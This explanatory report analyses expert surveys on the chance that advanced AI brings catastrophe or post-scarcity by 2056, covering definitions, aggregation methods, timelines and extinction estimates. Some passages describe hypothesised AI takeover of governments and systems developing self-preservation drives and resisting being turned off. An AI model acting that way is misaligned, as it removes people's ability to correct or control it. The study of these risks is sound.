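# The probability that advanced AI brings catastrophe or abundance within thirty years, and what expert surveys contribute to the estimate

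## What is being estimated, and over what period

Researchers, professional forecasters and economists have estimated the probability of two extreme results of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is catastrophe, in which AI kills a large part of humanity or people lose control of their future for good. The other is post-scarcity, in which nearly everyone can have nearly all material goods and services at negligible cost. Much of the evidence comes from two series of surveys. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) among authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and forecasters, has answered new rounds of questions since 2025. In conversation, people often give their "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, without a date, although the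 date matters a good deal. The deadline for both outcomes here is the end of 2056, thirty years after the end of 2026.

### What counts as advanced AI

The broadest term is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition specifies the effects of the AI but not its capabilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters often translate the term into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

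ESPAI defines its terms by what machines are able to do. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same test to occupations, and exists once someone could build, for every job, a machine that does it better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions are nearly equivalent, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Respondents still put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, and Grace and colleagues do not know why.

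Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but each survey sets its own threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition LEAP uses. That definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

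Suppose that in 2035 a company sells a system that does every desk job better than nine in ten professionals, but costs three times the human wage and cannot wire a house. This system is AGI by LEAP's definition. It is not HLMI, because wiring a house is a task and because the system costs more than the people it outperforms. It is not FAOL either, because no machine can take over the occupation of electrician. Whether it is transformative depends on what people do with it. If firms and hospitals barely use it, the world of 2040 will look much like today's. A system that excels at scientific research but cannot do plumbing, on the other hand, could transform the world without being HLMI.

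Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters tend to run together: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products and work, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electrification lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. If AI arrived in 2040 and spread at that pace, most of its abundance would come after the thirty-year window ends in 2056. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the precedent may well mislead. Catastrophe could come sooner than abundance, because systems that fall short of AGI could already be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology, and a dangerous capability can do harm before many people have access to it.

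### Catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

The most precise definitions come from a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. A global catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000.

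In permanent disempowerment, people survive, possibly in comfort, but can never again steer what happens to them. Extinction and permanent disempowerment together are usually called existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler option of equating existential catastrophe with extinction, arguing that analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes that leave people alive. "Global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, so the 10% line is one convention among several.

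Neither global catastrophe nor existential catastrophe is a subset of the other. If an AI system released a virus that killed 15% of humanity in two years, and societies then recovered, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems permanently took over governments and armies without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. One ESPAI question asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes the takeover but not the virus. LEAP's question, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), counts deaths, so it includes the virus but not the takeover. ESPAI and LEAP estimates may therefore differ because respondents were answering about different events.

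### Post-scarcity and its stand-ins

Post-scarcity concerns what almost everybody can get, while economic growth measures total output. Economists who write about AI use "explosive growth" for world output that rises by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. At 30%, output doubles about every two years and eight months. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 while nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Many people in such an economy could struggle to pay the rent despite the rapid growth.

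Cheap production alone does not guarantee abundance. In the model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation can free up resources even after people have bought more of the newly cheap goods. Rents on whatever is still scarce then rise, and how well off a household is depends on its income and on how much of the scarce assets it owns. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists land, energy, physical resources and human time as things that stay scarce whatever machines can do.

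Status is a harder case. Its supply cannot grow, because a distinction that everyone has sets nobody apart. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs that are satisfied only by being above the neighbours. He thought the first kind could be met but the second might be insatiable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a modern version, in which buyers pay a premium for live theatre and handmade goods precisely because nobody can scale them up. The definition of post-scarcity therefore needs both "nearly" and "material". A world with free food, medicine, clothing and transport would qualify even if a flat overlooking Central Park were still very expensive.

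In ESPAI, AI Impacts asked for the probability that HLMI's overall impact would be "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", which is different from post-scarcity. People might flourish in a world where goods still cost money, and a police state with plentiful goods would be post-scarce but not extremely good.

Catastrophe is therefore easier to ask about than post-scarcity. A survey question can name a countable event, such as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. Disempowerment is vaguer, but a question can at least name it. Post-scarcity has no agreed threshold, and to set one, someone would have to decide which goods count, what price is negligible and how many people may go without. Surveys ask about proxies instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists those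 used in the LEAP round on benefits: GDP growth, American life expectancy, deaths from three diseases, life satisfaction and the payment people would demand to give up AI for a month. These need not move together, and panellists expected rapid AI progress to raise growth considerably but leave life satisfaction almost flat. GDP has a particular weakness as a proxy because statisticians weight goods by what people spend on them, so a good that becomes nearly free counts for less and less. Turning any of these forecasts into a probability of post-scarcity requires a further judgement, which the respondents did not make.

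### Both, one or neither

AI could bring catastrophe, post-scarcity, both or neither by 2056. It could raise economic growth by a percentage point or two and disrupt some professions without producing either outcome. It could also produce both, if machines made goods almost free in the 2040s and escaped human control in the 2050s. Goods might even stay plentiful after humans lost control. The two probabilities therefore need not add up to 100%. Someone who gives 10% to catastrophe and 15% to post-scarcity, with each figure including a 2% chance of both, has 77% left for neither.

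The ESPAI question on overall impact cannot capture this possibility. Respondents divide 100% among five grades, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who expects twenty excellent years followed by extinction has to put the whole sequence under one grade, presumably the worst.

### Probabilities for an event that happens once

HLMI has never arrived, so its probability can't be calculated from past frequencies, as an insurer might do for house fires. Every number on this subject is therefore a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. A person's probabilities can still be tested if they give many of them. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

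The Brier score measures accuracy more fully because it also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes events that happen from events that don't. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose two of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. A forecaster who gave 90% to the two events that happened and 10% to the other eight scores 0.01.

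Under the same squared-error rule, where lower is better, if no catastrophe occurs by 2056, a forecaster who said 5% scores 0.0025 and one who said 0.5% scores 0.000025. Both scores are excellent, so they don't settle which estimate was better, even though the estimates differ tenfold. If a catastrophe does occur, the forecasters score about 0.90 and 0.99, which are both poor. Forecasters therefore have to build a good record on other questions, mostly short-range ones, and it is uncertain whether that skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

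### Different deadlines, and how to bring them together

Few sources use a thirty-year horizon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses future capabilities up to 2030. Other sources use horizons ranging from ten years to no limit.

| Source | Subject | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | When HLMI becomes feasible | 10, 20 and 40 years, in one version of the question |
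| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date in two versions, 100 years in a third |
| Grace and colleagues | Overall impact of HLMI | "In the long run" |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Scale of AI's impact on society | 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Arrival of AGI | Before 2100, then the year if it happens |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe, more than 10% of people dead | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
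| Korinek and colleagues | Growth, wages and unemployment | 2026 to 2030 |

ESPAI does contain one thirty-year question, on how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve, but the answers are grades of concern and not probabilities.

A probability for a century cannot simply be rescaled to thirty years, because the result depends on when the respondent expects the risk to occur. Suppose a respondent gives 10% to catastrophe within a century. If they think the risk is the same every year, about 3% falls in the first thirty years. If they expect HLMI in the 2030s and think the danger lies in the decade after it, nearly all of the 10% falls in those thirty years. The answer alone does not show which they had in mind. Without that information, survey answers can only provide bounds. For the same person and event, a later deadline can never lower the probability, so an answer for 2050 is a lower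 bound for 2056 and an answer for 2100 is an upper bound.

A better method splits the estimate into the date at which advanced AI arrives and what follows from it:

P(outcome by end of 2056) = Σ P(arrival in year *t*) × P(outcome by end of 2056, given arrival in year *t*), summed over *t* = 2027 to 2056

Arrival means the first year in which AI meets the chosen threshold, so it can happen in only one year. The second factor is a conditional probability, the chance of the outcome assuming that AI arrives in year *t*. It depends on *t* partly because of the time left. Arrival in 2030 leaves twenty-six years for the outcome to follow, while arrival in 2054 leaves two, which might be enough for a catastrophe but is surely too short to rebuild the world's farms, factories and power stations. Early arrival may also make catastrophe more likely in itself. Both optimistic and pessimistic LEAP forecasters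 told the Forecasting Research Institute that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

The sum omits catastrophes caused by AI that had not met the threshold at the time, so these need a separate term. Both factors also have to use the same threshold. LEAP's definition of AGI does not require the ability to do physical work, so a probability distribution over its arrival dates should not be multiplied by a risk estimated for machines that can do everything.

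## When AI researchers expect human-level AI

The latest round of ESPAI took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that researchers expect earlier dates than they did in the previous round. That round, in October 2023, was larger, with 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts released the anonymised answers from 2023, so outsiders have been able to reanalyse them and check how much the results depend on the method.

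### Who answers, and in what form

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 15% replied. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML, but Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from those two conferences had similar views to the full sample.

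Each person saw only some of the questions. On timing, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. AI Impacts split them at random between two versions of the question. In the fixed-years version, respondents gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For FAOL, the longest fixed horizon was 50 years instead of 40. This difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts has kept it so that results stay comparable across surveys.

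Estimates differ widely depending on which version of the question people answered. Those who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040, 17 years ahead, while those who named probabilities put that date at about 2057, 34 years ahead and just outside the thirty-year window. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

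### From three points to one curve

Either way, each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers turn these into an "aggregate forecast" in two steps. They first fit a gamma curve to each person's points. This is a smooth curve that climbs from 0 towards 100% over time, and two adjustable numbers set its shape. The fitting procedure chooses the two numbers that minimise

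(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²

where each *p* is a probability the respondent gave and each *q* is the curve's value for the same year. The organisers then average all the curves, year by year:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent *i*'s probability that the milestone arrives by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which the average, F, reaches 50%, even if no respondent puts the probability at 50% for that year. For example, if four people give probabilities of 95%, 90%, 10% and 5% for HLMI by 2047, the average is 50%, although all four are fairly sure of their answer.

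Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. The gamma curve looked like a weak point, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three given points. Some fits were very poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% probability after 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the aggregate barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

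The averaging method matters much more. Adamczewski tried using the median probability in each year instead of the mean. The median curve is lower at first, because a minority of respondents who give high early probabilities pull the mean up. It later rises above the mean, because another minority who give low probabilities even for later years pull the mean down. The median curve therefore suggests more certainty about timing, with most of the probability falling within fewer decades.

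Statisticians often recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1%. This method fails on the ESPAI data because many individual curves are at 0% or 100%, and a single one of these makes the aggregate 0% or 100% too. Adamczewski avoided this by capping the extremes, and found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every answer below 10% were 10% and every answer above 90% were 90%, which discards a lot of information. Even so, Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean.

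### The dates

When combined using the organisers' method, the 2023 responses gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour (FAOL), they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues compare these forecasts with those from earlier rounds of the survey.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
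| Respondents to the whole survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. During those fourteen months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and AI became front-page news. The mix of question versions does not explain the shift, since even the version that tends to produce later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for the two versions combined in 2022.

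Forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and the expected date moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the 32, it moved later. Part of the reason is that respondents expected AI to do most of these tasks within ten years, which left less room for the dates to move. But many researchers also seem to have changed their general outlook without working through what it implied for specific abilities.

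In 2016, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. In 2023, they gave it the same chance of arriving by 2027, so the early end of the forecast had moved two years later.

### Why occupations seem to take seventy years longer than tasks

The 2023 respondents' 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the two terms describe nearly the same state. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the gap but don't settle on one.

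The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. Respondents may therefore have allowed for wars or collapses only when answering about occupations. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The aggregate curves put the probability by 2056 at roughly 54% for HLMI and 23% for FAOL. Disruption alone could account for that difference only if respondents thought a disaster would more likely than not derail AI research within three decades.

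Respondents' own answers count against another possible explanation, that they thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and the natural and social sciences, with 77. Respondents also did not expect physical work to remain beyond machines for a century. Their aggregate forecast for a machine that can wire a new house was 17 years.

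Another possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction to think about feasibility and answered about adoption, so that 2116 is when they expect the last human worker to leave. Some may well have done so, but the lag would still be very long, even compared with electrification's.

The order of the questions may matter more. People who answered about FAOL had just given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of the hardest job of all. This draws attention to the fact that "every occupation" includes the slowest one to automate. People who answered about HLMI had no such prompt, and the answers to a separate question suggest that they did not take "every task" literally. That question asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The aggregate forecast was 27 years,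 or 2050, three years later than the date for machines that do everything better than people. Different respondents answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the groups should have held similar views.

If question order is the main cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL answers, the FAOL answers are more carefully considered, though thinking about the hardest case can also lead people to overestimate how long full automation will take. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gives the answers equal weight when pooling them, but concedes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable because it changes so much with the wording.

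Writers who report the survey's HLMI or FAOL date usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### The probability by 2056

None of the questions covered 2056, so the probability for the end of that year has to be estimated. Adamczewski lists the years in which each curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, and a straight line between the points on either side of 2056 gives an approximate value.

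| Curve, 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% | By end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, organisers' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | about 54% |
| FAOL, organisers' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | about 23% |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | about 30% |

Adamczewski's rerun puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110 rather than 2116, which barely changes the 2056 figure. The HLMI figure is probably a few points too low, because the curve flattens after 2047 and straight-line interpolation falls below it.

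The estimate should also be corrected downward, because the 2023 respondents placed nearly 10% of their probability on HLMI by the end of 2026, and it has not arrived. If that share is 9%, the probability of arrival by 2056 given no arrival so far falls from 54% to (0.54 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 49%. This correction accounts only for HLMI not having arrived. Progress since 2023 has also given researchers reasons to expect it sooner, as the 2024 respondents apparently did.

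One survey therefore supports estimates from about a quarter to somewhat over a half, depending on which question one uses and how one averages the answers. All of these figures also concern what AI will be able to do, not whether people will adopt it.

Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the averages do not show. On Adamczewski's pooled curve, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. Grace and colleagues found few traits that predict a respondent's forecast. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the others, while citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference.

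AI Impacts also asked how soon major changes would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. In a separate group, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. If HLMI came in 2047, only nine years would remain before the end of 2056, and much of the acceleration these researchers expect could come later.

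### Earlier polls and the question of scaling

Before ESPAI began, researchers answered similar questions in a poll first published in 2014, which *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes in full. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave a similar date for a 50% chance, 2047, but for a much harder achievement.

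The paper on the first ESPAI, conducted in 2016, was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median estimates of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation of labour, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. These round numbers suggest that many respondents meant "a very long time" and did not calculate their answers.

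In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result cannot be converted into a date, because a researcher could think that today's techniques will fall short and still expect someone to find better ones within ten years.

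AI has improved quickly since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though they were more accurate than superforecasters. In March 2025 Todd had named four drivers of progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to work on each answer, and building software that lets them act as agents. By October 2026 all four were still producing gains. This weakens the case for an imminent plateau, which some sceptics of scaling had expected. The 76% could still be right, since steady gains from current methods could stop short of AGI. Also, someone who in early 2025 took "current approaches" to mean only training larger models on more text could fairly say that much of the progress since then came from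 other methods.

Opinion also varies with where researchers work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and others at universities. The interviewees agreed that AI might improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A sample of 25 is only suggestive, but a survey's forecast date may depend partly on how many of its respondents work at the companies building the most advanced systems.

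## How good or bad AI researchers expect the outcome to be

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2,704 people answered a question about the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity. They were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

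The median respondent gave a 10% probability to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. The means were much higher, at 23% and 9%. Grace and colleagues also report separate medians for university and company researchers, which hardly differ. The last column below comes from a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two leading conferences, which Grace and colleagues cite for comparison.

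| Long-run impact of HLMI | Academia, 2023 (median) | Industry, 2023 (median) | Conference authors, 2019 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | about 13% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 2% |

Each respondent's five probabilities add up to 100%, but the academics' medians add up to only 75%. The gap arises because some respondents gave one outcome a very high probability, which raises the mean for that outcome but not the median.

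Ten invented respondents can reproduce the survey's medians and means. If they put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, the median is 10% and the mean is 23%. If they put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30%, the median is 5% and the mean is 9%. Four of the ten give the bad outcome at least 10%, and one gives it at least 25%, close to the survey's shares of 38% and one in ten. So "researchers put the risk at 5%" reports only the median of widely varying answers. In the 2022 round, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more.

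Unlike medians, the five means must add up to 100%. The two extreme outcomes total 32%, so respondents on average gave a 68% chance that even machines better than people at everything would lead to one of the three middle outcomes.

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys, while the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. When Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question in 2012 and 2013, their respondents gave the two bad outcomes a combined average of about 31%, including 18% for existential catastrophe. The most cited AI authors in their sample gave existential catastrophe only 8%, close to the ESPAI mean of 9% a decade later, which suggests that the higher overall figure depended heavily on who was surveyed.

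### Extinction and disempowerment

Because "extremely bad" is vague, AI Impacts added direct questions about extinction to its 2022 survey. The 2023 survey had three, and each respondent saw only one of them, chosen at random, in addition to the question with five outcomes.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
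| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same result | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. Since half the respondents gave 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Grace and colleagues also report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

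The result for loss of control looks impossible at first. The general question, about extinction caused by AI advances, includes cases where people cannot control an AI system and it wipes them out. It also covers other cases, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons that people controlled all along. One person answering both questions consistently could therefore never give the narrower event the higher probability.

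However, no one answered both questions, and the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the answers. Researchers tend to give round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. Just over half of the people who saw the control question gave at least 10%, so the median is 10%. For the general question, that share was four percentage points lower, just under half, so the median is 5%.

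The means differ by a more modest 3.2 points, but chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap. Its standard error, from the spread of answers and the size of each group, is

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The gap is about 2.7 times as large, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Wording probably explains most of it. In a 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people, and asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, though the first event includes the second, because a specific cause makes an event easier to picture. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have made extinction easier to picture in the same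 way. Some respondents may also have assumed that humans would be unable to control AI and estimated only how likely this was to end in extinction. That conditional probability can correctly be higher.

A second oddity is that researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, against 14% to 19% when asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment. An extremely bad outcome should be at least as likely as either of these. Grace and colleagues point out that the answers are close, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind involved extinction or disempowerment. That fits the medians better than the means. The question format may explain some of the gap, because people dividing 100% among five outcomes have to take whatever they give to extinction from the other four, while a standalone question has no such constraint. Some researchers may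 also class permanent disempowerment as bad rather than extremely bad, especially if people remained comfortable.

The two kinds of question also show different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a small fall, but it would be rash to conclude that researchers became less worried.

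### What the answers imply for 2056

None of these figures is a probability for the next thirty years, because the question with five outcomes assumes that HLMI arrives and then asks about the long run. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that not every researcher accepts the assumption. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2056, and an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance if it does, would put the chance of HLMI causing a catastrophe by 2056 at 2.5% at most, and lower if they expected the harm to take decades to follow.

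The three extinction questions do not assume that high-level machine intelligence is built, but two of them have no deadline. The third covers the period to 2123. The 2023 respondents gave extinction in that period a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, so their figures for 2056 could not have been higher.

The mean answer was only 1.8 points lower among respondents given a 100-year limit than among those given no limit, a gap that could well be due to chance. Either researchers expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century, or they weren't thinking as far ahead as the 22nd century.

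### Hope and fear in the same people

Grace and colleagues found that almost two thirds of the researchers they surveyed gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

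More than half of the researchers who gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, still expected AI to turn out well on balance. Overall, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome at least 5%. Optimists who did so made up about 33% of all respondents, since 68% were optimists and 48% of those gave it at least 5%.

A poll about optimism alone would reveal little about perceived risk. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors that Grace and colleagues cite, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, but any of those optimists could also have put the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%. A question about risk alone gives a more pessimistic impression. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though they could agree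 without thinking such a catastrophe was probable.

Most researchers also worry more about other harms than about extinction. In the ESPAI question on how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. Manipulation of public opinion came second, with 79%, followed at 73% by both dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong came seventh. The answers do not show whether respondents rated a scenario highly because it seemed likely or because it seemed terrible.

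A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open-ended question, what worried them most. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most named something other than extinction. This does not conflict with the ESPAI figures, because a researcher who thinks deepfakes are certain and extinction has a 5% chance might well name deepfakes.

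Experts give higher probabilities when catastrophe is defined more broadly. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's. MIT Sloan reports that 272 experts took part. They judged 5 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations, according to the University of Queensland (2026). The harms they considered included financial losses and authoritarian takeover as well as physical damage, so an outcome could count as catastrophic without bringing humanity close to extinction. The probabilities for the five categories can't simply be added together, because one event could fall into several of them.

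### Why experts disagree

ESPAI shows how widely researchers disagree but gives little information about why. To look for reasons, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and what they had read. Field had invited 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference. Two thirds of the 111 were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

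Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some answers tended to go together, and Field describes two outlooks. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People with this outlook tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent, and sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone intending it.

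The professions differed most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and second most on whether people can always turn AI off. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong agreement that they can, safety researchers averaged 1.29, industry respondents 2.71 and academics 2.93. The groups differed less on whether AI will have drives of its own, with safety researchers averaging 3.71 and the others about 3.35. This suggests that they disagree partly about what people could do about a misbehaving system, and not only about whether one would misbehave.

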